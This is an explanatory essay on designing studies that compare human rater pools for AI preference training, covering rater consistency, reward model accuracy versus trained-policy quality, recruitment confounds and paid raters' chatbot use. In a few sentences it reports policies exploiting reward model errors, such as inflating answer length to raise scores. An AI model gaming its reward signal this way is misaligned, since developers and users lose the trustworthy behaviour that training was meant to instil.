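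The adjustment only works if raters score some of the same answers. If nurses scored one set and crowdworkers another, the data couldn't show whether low scores came from harsh nurses or bad answers. The adjustment can also distort comparisons between populations. Nurses may give lower safety scores because they notice dangers that crowdworkers miss, and subtracting the nurses' average severity would then remove the expert judgment the developer is paying for. It is safer to correct for differences between individuals within each pool, and to use the reference labels to judge whether the harsher pool is right.

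### Consistency on repeated items

Showing a rater the same item twice reveals random error without any reference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues advise making repeats 5 to 8% of each rater's work, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the two showings. At 5%, a nurse with 20 repeats has to rate 400 items, which takes about 20 hours. The repeat should show the two answers in the opposite order, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent.

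A rater's consistency limits how accurate they can be. Suppose a nurse makes the same choice on 82% of repeats, without remembering the first choice. We would expect this if the nurse departed from their usual choice 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their accuracy can then be at most 90%, even if their usual choice is always right. High consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because a nurse who makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent. Twenty repeats measure one nurse's consistency only to within about 17 percentage points either way, so the pool's average is more informative.

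Ghafouri and colleagues checked two existing datasets for people who rated similar items inconsistently. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and 44 of those 136 were exact repeats. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. It has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that they judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

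They used a different measure of consistency when they found that filtering flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote the prompts at different levels of harm, so those on one theme can differ a great deal. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will have a higher ratio than someone who gives them all the same score, so the measure may penalise some of the better raters.

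The published 18.6% appears to add together the results of two separate comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared majorities from the whole pool with majorities from each half of it. Using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11, and the combined 28 is just under 18.7% of 150. Ordinary data would probably show fewer flips, because PluriHarms contains mostly borderline prompts, on which a small change in the raters can easily reverse the verdict.

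Even so, the more consistent half scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping the other half would make the labels stricter as well as less noisy. A developer who screens raters this way could change what the model learns about harm, and should settle the exclusion rules before seeing the results. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train any models on the filtered ratings, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

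### When groups answer different questions

Two groups of raters can interpret the same question differently, even if the raters within each group are consistent and agree with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical enough to act on. If nurses tend to read the word one way and crowdworkers another, the question lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it does not measure the same thing in both groups. Showing raters the same item again cannot reveal this, because each person may apply their own interpretation every time.

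The format of a question may also change what it measures. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people judge the same answers twice, once by scoring each answer alone and once by choosing between two. Agreement between people was almost the same in both formats (kappas of 0.38 and 0.40). But the kappa between each person's choices and the preferences implied by their own scores was only 0.50. Researchers who checked only the agreement between people would have missed this inconsistency.

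Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgements, to find out how each group reads a question. They also suggest testing for differential item functioning, which means looking for items that two groups answer differently even when their raters are similar overall. In the imaginary study, the nurses might favour any answer that mentions seeing a doctor, including on items where the reference labels say a visit is unnecessary. This could be a clinical habit, or they could be reading "less likely to lead to harm" as "less likely to miss an illness". The crowdworkers might be thinking about side effects. A short pilot with interviews from both pools would let the developer distinguish these explanations and rewrite the instruction before paying for thousands of ratings.

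## Whether the trained model should be the outcome instead

The developer's written claim is about the accuracy of ratings, but the developer is paying for a model that gives safer health advice. A direct test would train one policy on the nurses' ratings and another on the crowdworkers', then compare their answers to new questions. A measure taken on a trained model is a downstream outcome, and all the models trained on one population's ratings under one fixed recipe form a training arm. Whether downstream outcomes should replace label-level ones depends on how much of the difference between the groups' ratings carries over to the trained models.

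### The case for measuring the ratings

Measuring ratings is cheap, and it can also detect a difference between the pools with less data. Suppose the nurses are right 80% of the time and the crowdworkers 75%. A study would need about 1,100 ratings from each pool to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, before allowing for differences between individual raters. Now suppose training shrinks the gap, so that the policy trained on the nurses' ratings answers 92% of test questions safely and the policy trained on the crowdworkers' ratings 91%. The same chance of detecting that gap would require about 12,000 answers from each policy. Someone would have to judge them all, and repeating the training runs would add to the cost.

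A downstream result is also specific to one starting model, training algorithm and set of settings. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same four public reward models to train several language models, and the reward model that worked best for one language model was not always the best for another. If the developer switches to a new starting model next year, the rater group that came out best this year may no longer do so. The finding that crowdworkers overlook misplaced decimal points would still hold, and the developer would know from it what to fix.

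### The case for measuring the model

Users never see the ratings, and a pool with better ratings may not produce a better model. Random errors may average out in training. A reward model trained on enough similar items will rank the safer answer to the fever question first whether 75% or 80% of raters chose it, so the nurses' extra 5 points of accuracy could barely change the policy.

Experiments with deliberately damaged labels partly support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random and 0.757 with half random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of the pairs in a public preference dataset lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

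The swaps did narrow the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one reward model and 33% for a larger one. Swapping half the labels, which leaves no information in them, also raised the correlation between the reward model's scores and the length of the answers from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model trained without real signal may rely on length instead, which a policy can easily exploit.

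Training may amplify errors that raters share. If the nurses all believe the same outdated advice, the policy may learn to give it in nearly every answer on that topic. The nurses could therefore train the more dangerous model even though they would score higher on accuracy.

Methods that allow for random mistakes may not help here. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels to favour shorter answers and found that, when 20% or more were flipped, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, gives an example of amplification. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model wrote answers of much steadier length. That bias came with the smaller reward model, though, not with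 a particular group of raters.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested in *RewardBench 2* whether a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The first test used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training of the language model. The language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Across tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's benchmark score, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

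They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model lineage as the policy, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
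| Three controls trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five from a different lineage or trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Malik and colleagues use the term "on-policy" for reward models like those in the top row. Eight of the nine had benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, yet the policies trained with them all finished close to 60, and the best policy came from the reward model that scored 55.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all, 72.6, also gave the highest best-of-N result, but with PPO it barely improved on the starting model, apparently because it came from a different lineage.

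The similar scores in the top row may understate how much accuracy matters. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) from several settings, which gives a policy trained with a weaker reward model more chances to score well. A policy trained by DPO on one of the same preference datasets scored 60.3, so the data or the tests may also have limited the scores. The controls show that accuracy matters a great deal when it is very low. The worst control's accuracy was far below chance, and the score of the policy trained with it fell from 54.1 to 38.0.

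#### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so with a perfectly accurate reward model it always picks the best answer available. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. Razin and colleagues show that this can make training slow even when the reward model is accurate.

Suppose the policy writes answers A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly. In a simplified policy with a separate setting for each answer, the push that training gives to an answer is

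$$\text{push} = \text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its score} - \text{the policy's average score})$$

The average score is 0.5 in both cases. Answer A gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 from the second, which is 40 times weaker.

Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 40 would fix this example, and researchers do routinely put scores on a common scale. Rescaling doesn't help if a reward model spreads its scores widely over answers the policy never writes and bunches together the ones it does write. Razin and colleagues call the spread over the policy's own answers the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

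$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with each of six reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of correct preferences. They designed one of the six to rank every pair correctly but give scores that were close together. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model, so it does not mean that accuracy is usually harmful. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because a policy trained for long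 enough with an inaccurate reward model may start to exploit the reward model's errors.

For raters, this suggests looking closely at pairs of answers that the current model writes. If the answers are all fairly good, crowdworkers may be unable to tell them apart, and a reward model trained on their ratings will give the answers nearly equal scores. Nurses who can tell them apart might speed up training considerably, even if they are only slightly more accurate than crowdworkers on average over a broader set of items.

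#### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They attribute this partly to reward model errors that help the language model improve.

In one of their simulations, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and every other answer earns −1. If the policy starts out writing the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, correct scores push it towards the mediocre answer first, and it can stay there for a long time. If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer. In the same way, a pool of nurses who unfairly rejected vague but acceptable advice might train a better model than a pool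 that judged it correctly, even though their rejections would lower their measured accuracy.

#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Reward models can also choose correctly for reasons that fail later. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy (74.1% and 74.7%) on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. They used each to train the same starting model. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, even though its reward kept rising.

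Reward models sometimes choose the better reply for the wrong reasons, which may explain why their accuracy is only weakly correlated with the performance of the policies trained on them. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. A reward model picked that reply but praised its bullet points. When RRM-32B chose correctly on HelpSteer3, its reasons failed to match the reference reasons 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues therefore defined a score that counts a correct choice only if the reasons are also right. This score had a correlation of 0.947 with the performance of the trained policies, while the correlation for ordinary accuracy was 0.366.

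The paper does not report how many reward models these correlations cover, but its results are consistent with seven, six of them versions of Qwen3 in two sizes. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are about 0.90 for the new score and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the contrast comes from that one reward model, whose policy collapsed. The case is still a useful warning, because accuracy did not predict the collapse.

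A rater can be right for a bad reason too. A crowdworker might choose the fever answer that lists the warning signs because it is shorter. The choice counts as correct, but thousands of such choices would teach a reward model to favour short answers. The developer could ask both pools to give a one-line reason for their choices on a sample of items. Lai and colleagues scored reasons given by reward models, so it is unclear whether raters' reasons would predict the trained model equally well.

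### Reward models are not rater populations

None of these experiments compares groups of raters. GPT-4o, a language model, labelled one of the two main training sets in RewardBench 2. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used ArmoRM as a stand-in for human judgement. The reward models they compared also differed in ways unrelated to who rated the data, such as starting model and training method, and these differences caused some of the worst mismatches between accuracy and results. A comparison of nurses and crowdworkers would hold such factors fixed, so accuracy might be a better guide there.

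Reward model accuracy could also be a worse guide to the trained model's quality when comparing two rater pools than in experiments that randomly swap labels. The two pools' reward models will probably be close in accuracy, and a relationship that holds between terrible and good reward models may disappear between two good ones, as it did in the PPO experiments. The pools may also differ mainly in the errors their members share, which randomly swapping labels cannot reproduce.

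Ali and colleagues came closest to the comparison the developer needs, but they studied how models trained on different groups' ratings differ, not whether more accurate raters produce a better model. Research on reward models shows that a gain in accuracy may not improve the trained model. Nobody yet knows how often gains from hiring different people fail to do so.

### Who should judge the trained models

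A study that compares the trained models instead of the ratings still needs a reference standard for judging those models, and the choice of judge can decide the result. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories. Some of their reward models reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others answered directly. The reasoning reward models were more accurate at every size tested, but in seven of eight matched settings, training with the direct ones produced the story-writing model with the higher peak rating.

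The language model that gave those ratings had also supplied the reward models' training labels. Like the winning reward models, it answered directly. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and preferred those from the direct reward models' policies 42 times, close to an even split. The apparent advantage may therefore partly reflect preferences that the first language model shared with the reward models trained on its labels. Comparing stories in pairs also hid repetition in one setting, where 94% of the stories from the direct reward model's best-rated policy had the same opening line.

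Human judges can favour policies trained on feedback from their own group too. Nurses judging policies trained on other nurses' ratings may approve of advice that repeats their profession's mistakes.

Who should judge the trained models depends on the raters' role. If the ratings are evidence about facts, as in the developer's claim about safety, the judges need a standard from outside both rater pools. The developer could ask physicians to look for harmful advice and include test questions with a known danger. If the ratings are evidence about preferences, the people whose preferences matter should judge. If the raters had authority over how the model behaves, the judges should represent the same public the raters did.

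For questions of personal taste, even a well-chosen group may be too broad. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) judged trained policies against criteria specific to the user who asked each question. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of its PPO policy was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences. All three correlations are based on six reward models, too few to distinguish even 0.37 from zero.

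A language model can do much of the judging if its judgments match those of the right people on a sample. Ma and colleagues' model matched human ratings on which answer was better in 97.5% of pairs. They had built each pair from one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them, so agreement would probably be lower for answers from two similar policies.

#### When each group prefers its own model

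Suppose the developer has trained both policies and also wants to know which one people would rather use. The developer recruits nurses and crowdworkers who supplied none of the ratings, along with parents who use the service. Each judge sees answers from the two policies side by side and picks the one they would rather receive.

| Judges (illustrative) | Prefer the policy trained on nurses' ratings | Prefer the policy trained on crowdworkers' ratings |
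|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 62% | 38% |
| Crowdworkers | 41% | 59% |
| Parents who use the service | 50% | 50% |

A study with only nurses as judges would report a clear win for nurses' ratings, and one with only crowdworkers would report the opposite. Averaging the two groups gives 51.5% for the nurses' policy, which looks like a tie even though the groups strongly disagree. The table shows that the groups want different things and that training passed those differences on to the models, but it doesn't show that either group gives better feedback.

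If the parents had preferred the nurses' policy by 60% to 40%, the developer could say that nurses' ratings produce a model that parents like more. The developer could claim superiority only by the parents' standard, and would have to name parents as the deciding group before seeing the results.

Safety needs a separate test because the judges in the table said which answer they would rather receive, and Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians can prefer a model whose answers often fail on harmlessness. If the physicians find dangerous advice in 3% of answers from the model trained on nurses' ratings and 6% of answers from the model trained on crowdworkers' ratings, the nurses' ratings have produced the safer model, even though crowdworkers like it less.

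### Which outcome decides which claim

The primary outcome is the one that decides whether a study supports its claim, so it has to measure what the claim is about.

| Claim | Primary outcome | Is a label-level result enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses identify the safer answer more accurately | Accuracy of the ratings against reference labels | Yes |
| Nurses' ratings are better for choosing among answers that a fixed model has written | Quality of the answers picked by a reward model trained on each pool's ratings | No, but there is no need to train a policy |
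| Nurses' ratings produce a safer model | Harmful answers from the trained policies, according to independent judges | No |
| Nurses and crowdworkers want different behaviour from a model | Each group's choices on the same items | Yes, unless the claim is also about the trained models |

A developer deciding which pool to hire can start with the cheapest measure, the ratings, and move to more expensive ones only if the answer is still unclear. If one pool regularly prefers the more harmful answer on an important topic, the developer can rule it out for that topic without training a model. Consistently wrong preferences can make a trained model worse, as they did in the control whose policy fell to 38.0. The developer can also stop if the crowdworkers are non-inferior and their errors are no more concentrated on particular topics than the nurses' errors. There would then be little reason to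 expect the nurses' ratings to produce a better model, and the nurses cost five times as much.

If the nurses are clearly more accurate, the developer can then train a reward model on each pool's ratings, spending the same amount on each. At the earlier prices, that buys 800 ratings from nurses or 4,000 from crowdworkers. The developer then tests both reward models on new items with reference labels, topic by topic, and checks how far apart each one scores the current model's own answers. If the crowdworkers' reward model matches the nurses' on both measures, the nurses' advantage probably came from random errors in the crowd ratings, which extra crowd ratings can cancel more cheaply. The developer can then keep using the crowdwork platform, although this result would not prove that policies trained with the two reward models would be equally safe. If the gap remains, the crowdworkers probably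 share errors that more ratings will not remove.

Training policies is the last and most expensive step. A developer needs it to make any claim about the trained model's safety. It is also worth the money when either pool shows signs of shared errors, or when signing the wrong contract would cost more than the training runs.

The imaginary developer keeps accuracy as the primary outcome for the claim as written. But that claim ended with a promise to buy from the agency on the strength of accuracy alone, which now looks too hasty. Before collecting any ratings, the developer replaces the promise with a more cautious one:

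> If the nurses pass the accuracy test, we will buy only enough ratings to train and compare reward models, with the same budget for each pool. If the nurses are still ahead, we will do the same for policies. We will sign the full contract only if physicians from outside both pools find fewer harmful answers from the nurses' policies than from the other pool's, by a margin we set before training begins.

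## Recruiting the groups so that only the population differs

In most experiments, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else. The developer can't randomly assign people to be nurses, so the pools will differ in other ways too.

The developer's written claim is about two suppliers, so differences in their pay and screening are part of the comparison. Those differences become confounds if the developer also wants to know what nursing itself adds. For both questions, the developer should give the groups the same interface and instructions.

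| What may differ | How it could produce a gap | What to look for in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Platforms attract and vet different people | The same kind of rater does better on one platform than on another |
| Pay | Better-paid raters may take more care | Accuracy changes when similar raters get different pay |
| Screening tests | A strict test leaves only the best of one pool | Very different shares of applicants pass |
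| Training | One pool has practised on similar items | The gap is widest on the first items and then narrows |
| Instructions | The pools are answering different questions | Disagreement is concentrated where safety and tone conflict |
| Interface | Raters on phones skim long answers | The gap depends on the device |
| Time spent | Hurried raters miss details | Seconds per item differ, and quick ratings are less accurate |
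| Task experience | Regular raters know the format | Accuracy rises with the number of past tasks |
| Language | Second-language readers miss shades of meaning | The gap grows on wordy or idiomatic answers |
| Dropout | Only motivated raters finish | Those who left early were less accurate than those who stayed |
| AI tools | A chatbot makes the choice | Raters copy the items, or share a chatbot's typical mistakes |

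These signs are only hints, and some fit more than one explanation. For example, a gap between groups that grows with answer length could come from language or from small screens.

The choice of platform alone may greatly affect data quality. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a team led by Andrew Gordon recruited 5,200 people through 10 survey platforms. Companies with their own participant panels supplied better data on nearly all measures than marketplaces that combine other companies' panels. The companies' own panels cost more per person but were cheapest once the team counted only data of acceptable quality. Prolific, one of the companies in this market, employs Gordon and paid for the study, as Retraction Watch reports in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

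Developers may also be tempted to recruit a cheaper substitute for the specialists they are interested in. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run experiments on how much AI helps people with a task. One had studied legal work with law students because lawyers cost too much. If developers recruited nursing students in place of nurses, they would likewise learn about the students rather than the nurses.

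### AI use by paid raters

When crowdworkers ask a chatbot which answer is safer, their ratings reflect the chatbot's judgement instead of their own. Suppose nurses are right 80% of the time, unaided crowdworkers 75% and the chatbot 90%. If the crowdworkers use the chatbot for 30% of their ratings, their accuracy rises to 79.5%, which almost erases the nurses' 5-point lead. The developer might then choose the crowd platform because of the chatbot's accuracy, even though it could have used the chatbot directly for much less money. Majority votes would also help less, because people who ask the same chatbot share its mistakes.

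Participants' use of AI can differ greatly between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both platforms' participants had to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%, but these matching requirements did not produce similar pools.

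*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar estimate for Prolific, based on the keystrokes of 928 people between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter them. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a screening test could easily select people who use AI. But performance is not a reliable sign of AI use, because the people flagged in Xu and Malkin's study did worse than the others. Only 67.4% of them passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the rest.

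Some figures are much higher, but they depend on what the researchers counted. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is an upper bound, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

Estimates of the rate of fully automated participants conflict. Gordon's team detected them in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two teams used different tests, and Retraction Watch quotes a critic who says outsiders cannot check the one developed by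 Prolific. A developer would do better to measure AI use in both pools with one method than to rely on published rates.

Specialists use AI too. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using it. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts. Mercor said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

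Most of these studies looked for pasted text, which a rater who only clicks on answer A or B doesn't leave. The developer can log copying and switches between browser tabs, and ask for a typed reason on some items. It can also plant items on which popular chatbots choose the more harmful answer. If a pool does well on other items but fails these, its raters are probably using chatbots. Completion time is a poor guide to AI use. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference could be chance. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment in which people who admitted using AI finished 22% faster.

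That experiment also tested ways to prevent AI use by randomly assigning 720 Prolific workers to different restrictions as they summarised scientific abstracts. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% among workers who saw the text as an image and were asked directly not to use AI. But restrictions can backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song are testing technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties on about 3,000 people in a trial due to end on 31 December 2026 (*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, 2026).

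The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty in which people can admit to AI use without losing pay. The developer has to apply the same measures to both pools, because strictly monitoring only the crowdworkers would create a new confound.

### Separating the raters from the rating method

Machine translation offers a well-documented example of the problem. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated translations from a 2020 competition, covering 1,418 English-to-German passages and 2,000 Chinese-to-English passages. For each language pair, it compared ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines.

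In the competition, crowdworkers rated the Chinese–English translations from 0 to 100 by comparing them with a reference translation, and human translators' work came last of nine. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the same translations, human work came first. This reversal cannot be attributed to the raters alone, because the professionals also used a different method and worked from the Chinese original. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers collected three new sets of ratings, all from native speakers of the target language.

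| Raters | Method | People per language pair | Ratings per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | One score from 0 to 6 | 276 (German), 70 (English) | 1 |
| Professional translators | One score from 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Other professional translators | Marking errors | 6 | 3 |

The professionals who marked errors labelled each one by type and severity. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, while a passage too garbled to analyse cost 25. These were the resulting ranks for Chinese to English:

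| Translation | Crowdworkers, score | Professionals, score | Professionals, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tencent | 6 | 5 (tie) | 5 |
| OPPO | 4 | 5 (tie) | 6 |
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two professional rankings are identical apart from the tie. Crowdworkers using the same scale as the professionals ranked 17 of the 44 untied pairs in the opposite order. The crowd came much closer to the professionals on English to German. Both professional pools put the three human translations in the top three places, while the crowd put them first, second and fifth. All three pools ranked the seven machine systems in the same order except for Tencent's. Among the machines, it came second for the crowd, third for the professionals who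 gave scores and fourth for those who marked errors.

The rankings therefore depended more on who the raters were than on whether professionals gave scores or marked errors. But the crowd supplied one rating per passage and the professionals three, so the professionals' averages were less noisy. Chance may explain some of the reversals, because eight of the ten Chinese–English averages from the crowd lay between 4.99 and 5.11. There was also no outside standard of quality, and professional translators may simply like the way other professional translators write.

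The study tested only three of the four combinations of rater and method. It had no crowdworkers who marked errors, so it cannot rule out that having to mark each mistake would have helped crowdworkers much more than professionals, who perhaps look for mistakes anyway. If so, improving the method would have been a cheaper solution than hiring better-qualified raters.

As in Jha's reanalysis of MultiPref, the groups' rankings were similar despite disagreements that would matter in training. The rank correlation between the two professional pools' scores on individual passages was only about 0.5.

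*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) later filled part of the gap by asking bilingual speakers and translators to mark errors without classifying them and then give a score from 0 to 100. Their scores ordered 94.9% of pairs of translation systems the same way as an earlier evaluation by specialists in error marking, and a new group of ten such specialists matched that evaluation equally often. But the less specialised raters were still not crowdworkers. The two groups of specialists also differed greatly. One marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage and the other 3.37, with nominally the same method. Pools from one population can evidently differ this much, so the results of a study with a single pool of nurses may reflect that pool more than nurses in general.

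### Making the pools comparable

The easiest confounds to remove are the ones the developer controls. Both pools should use the same website, read the same guideline, practise on the same examples and work on similar devices. If the agency's nurses normally use their own software, it is worth paying to move them to the shared website, especially since interface differences could also affect the trained models.

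Screening is harder to equalise, because the same test can select very different shares of two populations. Suppose raters must get 80% on a quiz about childhood illness, and 90% of nurses pass but only 20% of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers who remain know more about childhood illness than most crowdworkers do. To find out what nursing adds, the developer should screen both pools for attention and reading ability, leave health knowledge out of the test, and report how many people passed.

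The developer could reasonably equalise pay in two ways. One is to offer everyone 40 dollars an hour, which gives both groups the same financial reason to take care. But that is far more than the crowdworkers usually earn and far less than the nurses do, so it might attract unusually capable crowdworkers and nurses who can't find better-paid work. The other is to pay everyone their usual rate, 15 dollars for crowdworkers and 60 for nurses. The job is then about equally attractive to ordinary members of both populations, but a sceptic can still say that higher pay caused the better ratings. Evidence on whether higher pay improves crowdworkers' work is mixed, so the developer can't dismiss this objection. Usual rates seem the better default, because the developer can test the effect of pay directly, while the wrong mix of people is difficult to correct afterwards.

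Recruiting each population through more than one channel helps to separate the effect of being a nurse from the effect of being recruited through the agency. Some registered nurses probably also work on the crowd platform, and the agency may have office staff with no clinical training.

| Accuracy (illustrative) | Nurses | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 80% | 76% |
| Crowd platform | 79% | 75% |

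Here, being a nurse adds 4 points in either recruitment channel, while being recruited through the agency adds only 1. If the office staff had scored 79%, the agency would have accounted for most of the original 5-point gap.

Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, used a similar design to study nationality. They collected safety ratings of 990 chatbot conversations from two pools of Indian and American raters. In the main round, one pool had 40 Indians and 32 Americans and the other had 12 of each, all using the same template. The Americans agreed with one another significantly more than the Indians did. The paper's summary also calls differences between the platforms significant, but its results section reports no significant differences between the two pools. With only 24 people in the smaller pool, the study could easily have missed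 a real difference.

Recruitment will not remove every difference between the groups, so the developer should record those that remain. Before the first item, raters can report their age, education, first language, rating experience, usual earnings and how often they use chatbots. The website can log their devices, time per item and where anyone drops out.

Weighting uses these records to make one pool resemble the other. Suppose 20% of the nurses and 80% of the crowdworkers are experienced raters.

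| Accuracy (illustrative) | Experienced raters | New raters | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Crowdworkers | 76% | 71% | 75% |

Nurses lead by 8 points among both experienced and new raters, but by only 5 overall, because more of the crowd is experienced. To give the crowd the nurses' mix of experience, the developer counts each experienced crowdworker as 0.25 of a person (0.2/0.8) and each new one as 4 people (0.8/0.2). This lowers the crowd's average to 72% and widens the overall gap to 8 points. The result is less precise because it now depends mainly on the few new crowdworkers, and a pool of 100 people gives about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones.

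Matching serves the same purpose by pairing each nurse with a crowdworker of similar age, education and experience, and leaving out anyone who can't be paired. Neither method can correct for anything the developer didn't record, such as an interest in medicine. Both are also unreliable when the pools barely overlap, as Leavitt warned.

Finally, the developer can randomly assign everything except the profession. It could recruit all the crowdworkers at 15 dollars an hour and, after they accept, raise the pay of a random half to 60 dollars. Any difference between the halves is then due to pay and not to who applied. If the better-paid half is no more accurate, pay probably does not explain why the nurses are more accurate. The developer could also give a random half of each pool a short lesson on warning signs in sick children. If the lesson makes crowdworkers as accurate as the nurses, the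 developer could train crowdworkers instead of hiring nurses, which would cost much less.

### When adjusting removes the effect

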